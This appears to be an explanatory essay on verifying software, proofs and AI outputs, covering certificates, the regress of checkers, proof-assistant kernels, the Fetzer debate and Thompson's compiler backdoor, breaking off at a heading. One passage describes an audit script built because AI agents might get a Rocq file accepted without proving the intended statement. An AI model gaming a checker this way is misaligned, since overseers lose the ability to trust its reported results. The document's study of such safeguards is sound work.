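# Who checks the checker? Verifying software and AI outputs, and the limits of human checking

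## What does it mean to verify a program, a proof or an AI's output?

Verification means establishing that something is correct. Engineers verify software before it goes into aircraft and banking systems, mathematicians verify one another's proofs before building on them, and a growing number of people have to decide whether to rely on an AI system's code, proofs and answers. Each case involves a *checker* (or verifier), a person, group or program that accepts or rejects a claim that something is correct. Each also involves a *specification*, the exact statement of what the program, proof or output must satisfy.

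Checkers make mistakes too, which raises the question of who checks them. The answer depends largely on what kind of checking was done and what the checker's approval means. A program that sorts a list of numbers is small enough to show the differences between kinds of checking, and widely used sorting programs have had instructive bugs.

### Testing a program and checking its output

Suppose a sorting program receives the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and returns 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) give a specification for sorting with two parts. The output must be in order, with no number larger than the one after it. It must also be a permutation of the input, with the same items, each appearing the same number of times. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it, a program that returned 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for every input would meet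 the specification.

The most common way to gain confidence in such a program is to run it on some inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The online textbook Software Foundations, in its chapter *Insertion Sort*, tests a sorting program on the first eleven digits of pi. Passing this test shows that the program sorts that one list correctly, but there are more than 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so nobody can test them all. Namjoshi and Zuck repeat computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain.

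Another approach is to check every answer the program gives, rather than the program itself. Checking the order takes a single pass through the output. Checking that the output has the same items as the input seems to take about as much work as sorting the list again. Namjoshi and Zuck avoid this work by making the sorting program record where each item came from. For the list above, the record is 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, which means that the first number in the output came from position 2 of the input, the second from position 4, and so on. The checker confirms that each output item equals the input item to which the record points, and ticks off the input positions as it goes. Suppose that a bug makes the program return 1, 3, 4, 5, 5. This list is in order and has the right length, but one of the 1s has become a 5. Any record that matches these values has to point to input position 5 twice, and the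 checker rejects it because that position is already ticked.

A record like this is a *certificate*, evidence that comes with an output and makes it easier to check. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes the general arrangement. A certifying program takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate, or witness, w. The checker accepts the three only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. The sorting certificate depends only on the specification, so a single checker can serve every sorting program that produces that certificate, however convoluted its code. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) recounts how the developers of one software library adopted this approach around 1995 and rewrote all their algorithms to supply certificates.

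### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker that accepts something incorrect commits a *false acceptance*, and one that rejects something correct commits a *false rejection*. *Soundness* means never accepting anything incorrect. A checker that looked only at the order of the output would be unsound, because it would accept 1, 3, 4, 5, 5. A checker that rejects everything is sound, so Namjoshi and Zuck also require *completeness*, which means that for every correct answer there is some certificate that the checker will accept.

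Some checkers trade a little soundness for convenience. UC Davis' *Lecture 11*, a set of lecture notes from 1997, describes a way to compare the items in two lists without a certificate. The checker picks a random number x from a large set, subtracts each input item from x and multiplies the results, then does the same with the output items. If the lists hold the same items, the two products are always equal. For the faulty output above, the difference between the products is 4(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5), which is zero only when x is 1, 3, 4 or 5. A checker that draws x from the whole numbers between one and a million therefore has a four in a million chance of missing this bug.

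False rejections often come from a test that is too narrow. According to course material from Brown University, a problem may have several right answers while the test accepts only one. If a program sorts people by age and two of them are 40, either may come first, and a test that accepts only one order will fail a correct program. Human readers can also wrongly reject a correct program. Csirmaz's *A simple algorithm with no simple verification* presents a short sorting algorithm that is correct but looks "evidently wrong" at first sight.

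### Proving a program correct for every input

A programming language has exact rules for what each instruction does. Together with the program's text, these rules determine the output for each input, so a program is a mathematical object and we can prove theorems about it. Alan Turing and others were already reasoning informally about programs in this way in the late 1940s, and in the 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed formal systems for doing so.

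Software Foundations states the theorem for a sorting program in one line: for every list, the program's output is a permutation of that list and is in order. The program, an insertion sort, sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the item where it belongs. The proof has the same structure. An empty list is trivially in order. If inserting an item into an ordered list always leaves the list ordered, then a program that sorts every list of n items also sorts every list of n + 1 items. A similar argument shows that the program neither loses nor duplicates items, so a few short lemmas are enough to prove the theorem for infinitely many lists.

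People usually write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, software in which a computer can check every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are examples. The user states a theorem and builds a proof of it, often with automatic search procedures. The proof then goes to the *kernel*, the small part of the software that decides whether to accept it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's kernel as a program with the minimum machinery for constructing expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. Even if the search procedures have bugs, the kernel should reject any faulty proof they produce. The kernel is part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a verification result to hold. The trusted base also includes the hardware and, for anyone who relies on the program as it actually runs, the compiler that translates it into machine instructions.

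None of this machinery can establish whether the specification is the right one. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. If the definition of sorting left out the permutation requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass as verified. Real cases are subtler. *SoK* (Böhme, 2024), a review of guarantees in software security, cites a bug in the formally verified compiler CompCert that escaped notice because the specification was incomplete.

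TimSort shows how much can depend on the exact claim being verified. Tim Peters designed this sorting algorithm for Python in 2002, and it later became a default in Java and Android. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that this put it on billions of devices. TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order and keeps their lengths on a stack while it merges them. Each length should exceed the sum of the next two. If that rule held throughout, the lengths would grow so fast that a stack with 40 places would be enough for any Java array. An earlier bug in the Java version had been marked as fixed, but when de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues tried to prove the code correct in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2017), they found that it restored the rule only near the top of the stack. With the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, for instance, the program merges 25 and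 20 into 45 and then stops, although 120 is now less than 80 + 45. They then constructed an array of 67,108,864 items that needed 41 places and crashed the program.

The team then used a verification tool called KeY to prove that a repaired version always finishes and never crashes in this way, but they did not prove that it sorts. Python adopted their repair, but Java's developers kept the old algorithm and enlarged the stack, relying on another of the team's claims, about how often the rule could fail. That claim rested on a lemma with a small error in its hand-written proof. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, discovered the error and built an input that needed 50 places where Java now allowed 49. The machine-checked result still held, because it concerned a different version of the program. Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues, in *Proving JDK’s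 Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, proved the code of Java's other main sorting routine correct, although one of the claims its programmers had written alongside it was false.

### Checking the system or checking each output

A proof about a program covers every future run, whereas a certificate covers a single run. The wider guarantee can take much more work. Namjoshi and Zuck compare both approaches on a standard compiler step, with about 1,000 lines of code in each case. Proving the step correct for all inputs took roughly 10,000 lines of Rocq and more than a person-year of expert effort. Making it produce a checkable certificate on each run took 200 additional lines and three person-weeks. This is only one comparison. A certificate also cannot make a program return an answer; when TimSort crashed, for example, there was no output to check.

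The distinction is especially useful for AI systems because a checker can examine a sorted list or a formal proof without knowing anything about the model that produced it. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026), in *Certificates in AI*, use the term "certifiable machine learning" for systems that deliver verifiable certificates along with their results. This approach requires a specification, but Namjoshi and Zuck consider it an open question how to certify machine-learning models on tasks whose specifications are imprecise or incomplete. Those tasks probably include much of what people ask of a chatbot.

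### Why checking can be easier than producing

The Hamiltonian path problem is to find a route along the roads on a map that visits every town exactly once. Twenty towns can be visited in about 2.4 billion billion orders. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but no known method stays fast on every map as the number of towns grows. Checking a proposed route is trivial by comparison, because a program only has to confirm that the route includes each of the twenty towns once and that the nineteen roads it uses exist. Problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate, such as a route in this example, that a program can check quickly make up the class NP.

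The advantage may disappear when the answer is "no". A route proves that a route exists, but there may be no equally simple way to show that none does. One option is to translate the problem into a logical formula and supply a step-by-step proof that nothing satisfies it. Each step is easy to check, but there may be a huge number of steps. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) mentions a computer-generated proof that takes up 200 terabytes.

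Where short certificates do exist, it hardly matters how they were found. Giacobbe (2025), in *Neural certificates*, uses this to verify systems with machine learning. A neural network learns to propose a certificate that a system behaves correctly, and a symbolic reasoning program then checks the proposal. If the network proposes an invalid certificate, a sound checker will reject it, and the user gets no certificate.

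### Yampolskiy's classification of verifiers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, observed that mathematicians had studied proofs in great depth but had given little attention to whoever or whatever checks them. His 2016 paper proposes studying the verifier as a mathematical object in its own right, and makes a first attempt at classifying verifiers by domain, type and property.

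The domain is what the verifier checks. Besides mathematical proofs, Yampolskiy lists software, scientific theories (which a verifier would run as simulations and compare with measurements), solutions to NP problems, and the behaviour of AI systems in environments their designers did not foresee. The type is what the verifier consists of, which may be a single mathematician, the whole mathematical community, a mechanical proof checker, or a hybrid of person and machine. Yampolskiy adds hypothetical types, such as an oracle that can solve problems no computer can, and a superintelligent verifier that can check every decidable proof.

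The properties are more varied. For example, a designated verifier is the only party who can confirm that a proof is correct, a meta-verifier checks other verifiers, and a self-verifier checks itself. The categories overlap, and a verifier may well have several properties. A proof assistant's kernel, for instance, is a mechanical verifier that many users assume is correct without checking it. Three of the properties correspond to different ways of responding to the demand that every checker have its own checker.

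An axiomatically correct verifier is one whose correctness people accept without justification, as they accept an axiom. Verification by such a verifier, called *axiomatic verification*, gives a definite verdict and requires no further checking. But if the verifier has a flaw, any result that depends on it may be wrong, and no other part of the process will reveal the error.

Yampolskiy's gradual verifier determines what percentage of a program's statements are already guaranteed to be safe. The corresponding method, *incremental verification*, establishes correctness one part at a time, so people can benefit from the verified parts before the work is complete. It fails when the error is in a part nobody has checked yet, or when individually correct parts depend on incompatible assumptions about one another.

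*Probabilistic verification* means checking randomly chosen parts or properties. It puts an upper limit on the chance of missing an error, and more checks can lower that limit. For a proof, the verifier examines more and more parts and arrives at a probability that the theorem is correct. The limit depends on the choices being truly random. If an attacker could predict that the sorting checker would pick x = 3, the faulty list 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 would pass every time.

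## If every checker needs a checker, can anything be verified?

The program that rejected the faulty list 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 might itself have a bug. Its author could write a second program to look for that bug, but the second program might have bugs too. This is the *regress of verifiers*, in which every checker seems to need another checker, endlessly. Philosophers have long known the general form of the problem, in which every reason for a belief needs another reason to support it. Mathematicians and computer scientists met it again when they began using machines to check proofs.

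### The argument

In *Passages of Proof*, Calude, Calude and Marcus start from the usual view that a proof is a series of steps and that checking every step shows whether the proof is correct. They then ask what happens if the person or computer checking it makes a mistake. A second agent has to check the first one's work, and a third has to check the second's. Eventually there is nobody left to ask, and in principle "they could all have made a mistake".

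In *Mechanizing Proof*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked whether a strict notion of machine-checked proof would require formally verifying the proving software too, and recalled Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. The philosopher James Fetzer had already raised the problem for software in *Program verification* (1988). He wrote that when a proof is supposed to tell us about a physical machine, we have to ask "How do we verify the verifiers?", which invites "a regress of relative verifications". He called a verification relative if it depends on experience of the physical world and is therefore never conclusive.

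The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A checker's acceptance makes a result certain only if it is certain that the checker made no mistake.
2. Every checker, human or machine, can make mistakes.
3. The only way to become certain that a checker made no mistake is to bring in a fresh checker.
4. The supply of checkers is finite.
5. Therefore every chain of checks ends with a checker that nobody has checked, and no result is certain.

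Few people would dispute that checkers make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error in it for eleven years. The word "fresh" in the third premise rules out a checker that vouches for itself. Yampolskiy's reason is that such a checker might contain an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct. He adds that the last link in the chain is typically a single human being, whose inner workings nobody can verify with current technology.

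### Certainty and justified confidence

Even if no check makes a result certain, it doesn't follow that no check gives us good reason to believe a result, or that verification is pointless. The premises concern what could go wrong in principle, not how often it does. Ruling out justified confidence would require the further premise that a checker's acceptance counts for nothing until someone has shown the checker to be free of mistakes. Hardly anyone applies that standard elsewhere. Doctors rely on blood tests with known error rates, although any particular test kit might be faulty.

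People can also test a checker without a second checker, by giving it cases whose answers they already know. The computer scientist John Regehr once wrote a tool that calculates the most memory a small embedded program could need for its call stack, the area that holds its unfinished tasks. In a blog post on who verifies the verifiers, Regehr concedes that there was no proof, formal or otherwise, that the tool was right. The evidence came from running real programs and comparing their highest observed memory use with the tool's predictions. The predictions were exact in simple cases and erred on the safe side in complicated ones. As Regehr says, the tool could still have bugs, but these results are a reason to trust it somewhat.

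Yampolskiy concludes more modestly that a chain of verifiers never gives a complete guarantee, "only asymptotically increasing probability of correctness". He expects probabilistic methods to provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for. He also infers from the regress that AI systems are unverifiable, but he applies the same standard to his own paper, whose argument he says is "not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". Whether the probability keeps rising towards 100% depends on how the checks can fail.

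### How much doubt a fallible checker leaves

Suppose that one program in ten has a defect. A checker misses 5% of the defective programs and accepts all the correct ones. Out of 10,000 programs, 1,000 are defective, and the checker accepts 50 of them along with the 9,000 correct ones. The share of defective programs among those accepted is therefore 50 in 9,050, or about 0.55%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any numbers. If d is the chance of a defect before the check and m is the chance that the checker misses it, then the chance of a defect after acceptance is

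dm / (dm + 1 − d).

If there is also a 1% chance that the checker is broken and accepts everything, the chance of missing a defect becomes 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 100%, or 5.95%, and the chance of a defect after acceptance rises to about 0.66%. The check is slightly less informative, but it still reduces the chance of a defect from 10% to under 1%.

The regress does not end there, because the 1% figure must itself be justified. Suppose it comes from an audit of the checker, and that without a proper audit the chance of a broken checker would be 10%. If there is a 1% chance that the audit was worthless, the chance that the checker is broken is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or 1.09%. The audit's own 1% may rest on a review with the same weaknesses, and so on. In general, if the chance of a broken checker is b after some number of levels of doubt, adding one more level makes it 0.01 + 0.09b.

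| Doubts taken into account | Chance that the checker is broken | Chance of a defect after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5525% |
| The checker | 1% | 0.6568% |
| The checker and its audit | 1.09% | 0.6661% |
| The checker, its audit and the review of the audit | 1.0981% | 0.6670% |
| Infinitely many levels | 1.0989% | 0.6671% |

Each new level adds about an eleventh as much doubt as the one before, so the total stays small even if the levels never end. This is because each doubt matters only if something has already gone wrong one level down. A worthless review makes a worthless audit more likely, which makes a broken checker more likely, which makes a missed defect more likely, but none of these failures guarantees the next.

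The doubts stop shrinking if a failure at any level breaks everything below it. Suppose that a worthless audit meant that the checker was certainly broken, and likewise at every level above. After a hundred levels, the chance of a broken checker would be 63%, and the chance of a defect after acceptance would be 6.8%. With more levels, the chance of a defect would climb back to 10%, its value before any checking. This assumption is odd for audits, since a careless audit does not damage a working checker, but it may fairly describe the parts that a checker runs on. A compiler error or a faulty chip can ruin a check by itself, so the risks from such parts add up. A checker that depended on a hundred of them, each with a 1% chance of failing, would be very unreliable. But the number of parts is finite, and engineers can reduce it.

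Repeating a check also has a limit. Suppose a working checker makes random choices, so that each run has an independent 5% chance of missing a defect. If the checker accepts a program repeatedly, the chance that a working checker has missed something shrinks towards zero, but the 1% chance that the checker is broken remains. The chance of a defect therefore never falls below about 0.11%, and Yampolskiy's rising probability approaches 99.89%. Raising it further requires a different kind of check that does not share the first one's faults.

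The chance that an accepted program is defective also depends on how common defects are and whether they are deliberate. If half of all programs had defects, a program accepted by a checker that certainly works would have a 4.8% chance of being defective, instead of 0.55%. A checker that misses 5% of accidental mistakes may miss far more of the defects designed to get past it.

### Stopping, going in a circle and carrying on

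Ancient sceptics argued that a chain of reasons must stop at something that has no further support, return to a reason already given, or go on forever. They considered all three options unsatisfactory. Later philosophers have defended each of them, as foundationalism, coherentism and infinitism respectively, and each has a counterpart in verification.

Aristotle thought that proof has to stop at principles that nobody can prove. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, quotes Aristotle's requirement that these starting points be true, "primitive" and more familiar than the conclusion. In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert required only that axioms be reasonably straightforward and lead to no contradictions, not that they be undeniable truths.

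Ending the regress of checkers means accepting some checker without a proof that it is correct, which Yampolskiy calls axiomatic verification. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended this in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He argued that the verifier is a single program, so if many people are going to use it, it may be worth a great deal of human work to make sure that it is right. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes how the theorem prover Milawa puts this into practice with a series of eleven proof checkers. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by ordinary reading and discussion. Each higher level accepts new kinds of step, which makes proofs shorter. Level 11 finds proofs that every level is faithful to Level 1, but nobody has to trust Level 11 at that stage, because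 the lower levels check translated versions of these proofs.

The same approach is useful for AI-written proofs. *ProsaBuddy (2026)* presents AI agents that write Rocq proofs about real-time systems, in which tasks have to meet deadlines. An agent might get a file past Rocq without proving the intended statement, so a script audits each submission. It confirms that Rocq accepts the file with no unfinished goals, looks for forbidden commands inside the proof, and compares the file with the original to check that the agent changed nothing outside the proof except to import trusted libraries. The developers list the script and several other components as things they rely on, but they do not have to rely on the tools that agents use to search for a proof.

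A checker that lacks a proof of correctness can still have other evidence in its favour, so the choice of where to stop checking need not be arbitrary. In 1996 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a new computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, and Calude and colleagues quote their admission that the compiler and the hardware "have to be taken on faith". This did not worry the four mathematicians much, because an error would have to appear in exactly the same way on every compiler and operating system they used, and they thought this far less likely than a human mistake in so much case-checking. Regehr likewise recommends very small proof checkers, with different versions running on different hardware and software.

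Going in a circle means using a checker to verify itself. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* reports a proof, carried out inside HOL Light, that a detailed model of HOL Light's own core is correct. The model left out the mechanisms for introducing new definitions. An unsound checker might approve a false proof of its own soundness. McCarthy grants that self-verification is not conclusive in principle, but he recommends it as his second answer to the regress because he thinks real bugs are unlikely to take the particular form that makes a verifier wrongly approve itself.

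Bayes' theorem shows when he is right. Suppose the earlier checker, with its 1% chance of being broken, is used to verify itself, and that a working checker would pass. If a broken checker accepts everything, it would pass too, so we learn nothing. If only one broken checker in ten would pass, then passing lowers the chance that this one is broken from 1% to about 0.1%. A circular check can therefore be good evidence, though it cannot be the only evidence.

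The remaining option is to verify the verifier with another verifier, as was also done for Milawa. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* reports a proof in a different proof assistant, HOL4, that Milawa's kernel proves only true statements when it runs on a particular verified version of the Lisp programming language. The theorem extends from the meaning of Milawa's logic down to the machine code of an x86 processor. It implies, for example, that Milawa can never prove that true equals false. A reader could still doubt HOL4. Infinitely many checks are impossible, but the table above suggests that they are also unnecessary if the doubts shrink quickly. Together, the levels beyond the review of the audit add less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

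Adding another checker helps less when nobody knows how reliable it is. In *Viva La Vida (2026)*, AI agents searched for proofs on an open problem while other AI components judged their work. Three runs produced only 12 verification events, too few to estimate the error rate meaningfully, and no expert settled the three disputed approvals. The experiment also could not separate the benefit of using a second model from that of simply asking again. Its developers conclude that without an external proof checker, the supervising layer is itself "a critical trust boundary". Adding a supervisor for that layer would lengthen the chain of checkers, but their error rates would still be unknown.

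### A proof about a program and the machine that runs it

Fetzer's main argument in 1988 would apply even to an infallible verifier. We can prove things about an algorithm by pure deduction because it is an abstract structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and we learn how physical systems behave only from experience. He concluded that program verification, understood as a completely reliable way of guaranteeing what programs do, was "not even a theoretical possibility".

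His target was a famous vision of programming that Vardi, in *Program Verification*, traces to the 1969 article in which Tony Hoare presented his formal system. Hoare called programming "an exact science", in which people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, Rapaport's (2012) bibliography of the debate, reproduces a more careful passage. Hoare wrote there that once people had established with mathematical certainty that a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware were correct, they could predict results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

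The article appeared in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large professional computing society, and set off a furious exchange. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees about physical hardware, and of ignoring work on verified compilers, operating systems and hardware. They also objected that his reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science.

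Fetzer answered that the promise was in the writings of Hoare and Dijkstra. He argued that the work he had supposedly ignored was subject to the same limits, because compilers and computers were physical things too. He denied having said that verification was useless, but said people should not pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance. He also suggested that his critics ride on a cruise missile that reprograms itself in flight, to demonstrate that its programs could be verified. The magazine's editor, Peter Denning, defended publication and noted that the article had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

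Other replies were calmer, and the logician Jon Barwise summarised several of them later that year. By his account, Bevier, Smith and Young argued in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that the gap between program and machine becomes very small at the level of individual logic gates. They accepted that a physical AND gate does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function, but argued that denying any useful relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. They saw verification as a way to make highly accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell, whom the magazine had invited to put the dispute in perspective, blamed both verification researchers for overselling their work and Fetzer for confusing the reasons a program works with the weaker reasons people have for believing that it does.

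Barwise thought that both sides were prone to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it represents. A proof of correctness is about a model of the program and the computer. It applies to the real computer as far as the model fits, and we can usually learn how well it fits only from experience. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and Barwise saw no reason to be more pessimistic about computers than about anything else, because engineers understand the machines they build unusually well. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, complained that Barwise's account of the debate had dropped the words "in any given environment" from Hoare's sentence about exact science. Barwise restored them but replied that the ambiguity remained, because "environment" can mean either a physical computer or an abstract model of one.

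Regehr gives an example of a model that did not fit real computers. Binary search finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the range where the item could be. The programmer Jon Bentley published a proof that a version of it was correct. His deduction was valid, but it assumed that the computer's integers could be as large as needed, and in 2006 Joshua Bloch pointed out that the proof fails for integers of fixed size. To find the middle, the program adds the two ends of the range and divides by two. With 32-bit integers, the largest value is 2,147,483,647. If the ends are 1.2 billion and 2 billion, the sum is too large, and on a machine where such sums wrap around it becomes −1,094,967,296. The program then looks for the middle of the list at a negative position.

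The gap widens when a program has to affect the world. McCarthy imagines a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. One specification might require it to clear a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question about its text and the programming language. Another specification might require the planes to land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio and whether the pilots obey. Any proof about that has to assume a theory of how pilots and planes behave. Barwise makes a similar point about users, whom he considers much harder to model than the solar system.

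The two sides ended up disagreeing less than the tone of the letters suggests. McCarthy and Barwise both described verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and Fetzer wrote in a 1990 Usenet discussion that he had consistently maintained it could exist as one. Some critics have still tried to refute him outright. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that every program provably meets a trivially true specification. This contradicts the claim that nobody can verify a real program, but it doesn't affect Fetzer's more important claim, because a trivial specification contains no information about what the machine will do.

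Lawrence Paulson was one of the Cambridge researchers who wrote to the magazine in 1989. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that the objection works only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. Some people may have thought this, since McCarthy had described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test programs on individual cases. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein what was left to test in seL4, an operating system core whose functions have all been verified. Klein's list included the system's speed and timing, how it works with other software, whether its interface is what the designers intended, and code inside the verified core that the proof assumes to be correct.

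## What has to be taken on trust, and how small can it be made?

Klein's list for seL4 ended with code that the proof assumes to be correct. Every verified result depends on such assumptions, so engineers try to make the trusted base, the code assumed to be correct, small enough to read. They have had most success with the kernels of proof assistants, the smallest of which are a few hundred lines long. But these kernels also need a compiler, an operating system and a processor, which are much larger.

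### Restricting who can create a theorem

One way to keep a proof assistant's search procedures out of the trusted base dates back about half a century. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls that the computer scientist Robin Milner designed the programming language ML to support proof assistants. ML has *abstract types*, kinds of data that only a designated set of functions can create. Milner's proof assistant, LCF, made theorems an abstract type that only the functions for the rules of logic could create.

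One such function takes the theorems "if 6 is even, then 36 is even" and "6 is even" and returns the theorem "36 is even". If the second theorem is instead "8 is even", the function returns an error. The rest of the system can look for proofs by any method, including guesswork, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle follow this *LCF design*, and HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long.

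Even a short kernel can contain bugs. In a mailing-list discussion that includes Schmalz, one contributor wrote that most HOL systems, and perhaps all of them, had at some point had problems with delicate operations such as substitution. For example, for every whole number x, there is a whole number y different from x. Replacing x with 5 gives "there is a y different from 5", which is also true. But replacing x with y gives "there is a y different from y", which is false. The kernel has to rename one of the variables first, and a programmer can easily overlook a case where this is necessary.

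The LCF design also relies on the programming language to stop other code from forging theorems. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's developers, has pointed out that even a fully proven theorem module would be unreliable in an unsafe ML environment where users could tamper with it. Lean has a different design but had a similar problem in July 2026. According to a release note from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have cheated by cruder means.

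### Proofs that a separate program can recheck

If a proof assistant writes out the complete proof as data, a separate program can check it without running any of the code that found it. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small, independent program can check the proofs it produces. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began building a language for machine-checked mathematics in the late 1960s.

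In Lean and Rocq, the written-out proof is a *proof term*. Both systems treat a statement as a type and a proof of it as an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its halves. To check this proof, a program works out the function's type and checks that it matches the statement, much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a number does not return text.

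A proof term is a certificate, like the record of positions that came with the sorted list, and anyone can write a checker for it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete second checker for Lean 4. It can recheck all of Mathlib, the main human-reviewed library of mathematics in Lean, and runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own kernel.

Exporting a proof to an outside checker is also, according to *Trust*, the only way to avoid relying on the parts of Lean outside the kernel, such as the elaborator, which turns what the user types into formal expressions. The user still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the outside checker's developers implemented it correctly, and that the compiler or interpreter they used works. The checker probably also depends on someone else's library for handling large numbers.

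### How much belongs in the kernel?

In July 2026, Lean's kernel and a separate checker called Nanoda both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the kernel's error to its handling of nested inductive types, such as trees in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. Paulson, who created Isabelle, took this as evidence that some kernels contain too much.

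The kernels of Lean and Rocq have built-in rules for inductive definitions and recursive functions. In set theory, or in the simple type theory of HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, people can construct both from a handful of axioms without adding to the kernel. Paulson likens the built-in rules to postulating what we want, which Bertrand Russell said has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

The even numbers provide a simple example. Their inductive definition states that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is even. A kernel with built-in inductive definitions checks that this definition has a permitted form and then adds it as a new rule. The other approach turns the definition into an operation on sets:

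F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n is in S}.

Applying F repeatedly to the empty set gives {0}, {0, 2}, {0, 2, 4} and so on. The even numbers are the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Such a set exists whenever the operation is *monotone*, which means that adding members to S never removes any from F(S).

The definition "n is in S exactly when n is not in S" is nonsensical. The corresponding operation is not monotone, so the theorem does not apply and the user cannot complete the definition. A kernel with built-in definitions, by contrast, needs its own test to reject this one. If the test has a gap, someone may be able to use it to prove a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction.

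Paulson admits that the honest toil is "like breaking rocks", although Isabelle now automates much of it. There are also good reasons to put more in the kernel. People who use Lean and Rocq often want to write programs in the same language as their proofs. The kernel can run a function that is built into it, but a function constructed from set theory is, in effect, a table of inputs and outputs that somebody has proved to exist. Speed also matters because some proofs involve long calculations. HOL Light has to justify every step of a calculation with its basic rules, whereas the kernels of Lean and Rocq can evaluate recursive functions directly. Lean's kernel also has shortcuts for whole numbers and text.

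The code that provides this speed has had serious bugs. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, which the developers maintained before the system was renamed Rocq, lists 49 fixed bugs, not counting one that was probably harmless. The largest group, with 19 bugs, is in the code for evaluating expressions and comparing the results. One of these bugs, a faulty translation of names, led the system to treat True and False as the same thing. A forum post, *Coq trusted kernel code size*, cites an older estimate of 18,000 lines of trusted code and one critical bug a year. Bug counts depend on how many people are looking, so they are weak evidence for comparing systems. Still, each feature inside a kernel, unlike one outside it, is another place where a soundness bug can occur.

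Paulson goes further and argues that storing proof terms wastes memory, like towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Coq's bug list appears to contain such an error, which Enrico Tassi found by running Coq's standalone checker, coqchk, on a large mathematical library. Coq had failed to save some logical constraints in its compiled files, which could have let an inconsistency through by accident. But coqchk comes from the same team as the kernel, and other bugs on the list affected both programs.

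### Thompson's attack on the compiler

A proof about a program usually concerns its source code, the text that programmers write. Computers run an executable, which a compiler produces from that text. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who were examining the security of an operating system for the US Air Force, observed that a compiler could hide malicious code in the programs it compiles, including future versions of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the attack famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It has four steps:

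1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the operating system's login program and inserts a secret password whenever the compiler translates it.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions whenever the compiler translates that.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source with an honest compiler, which produces a corrupted executable.
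4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source and installs the corrupted executable.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. But whenever somebody recompiles the compiler with the corrupted executable, the new executable is corrupted too. The secret password would still work even if there were a valid mathematical proof that the compiler's source is correct.

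Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed it. He also corrupted the disassembler, a tool for inspecting executables, so that it concealed the hidden code. He later said that the compiler had never left Bell Labs. The attack can fail when programmers change the programs it targets, because the hidden code may no longer recognise them. An attacker can add several triggers in case one stops working. Thompson noted that a similar attack could use other programs that process code, or even a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to find.

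### Diverse double-compiling

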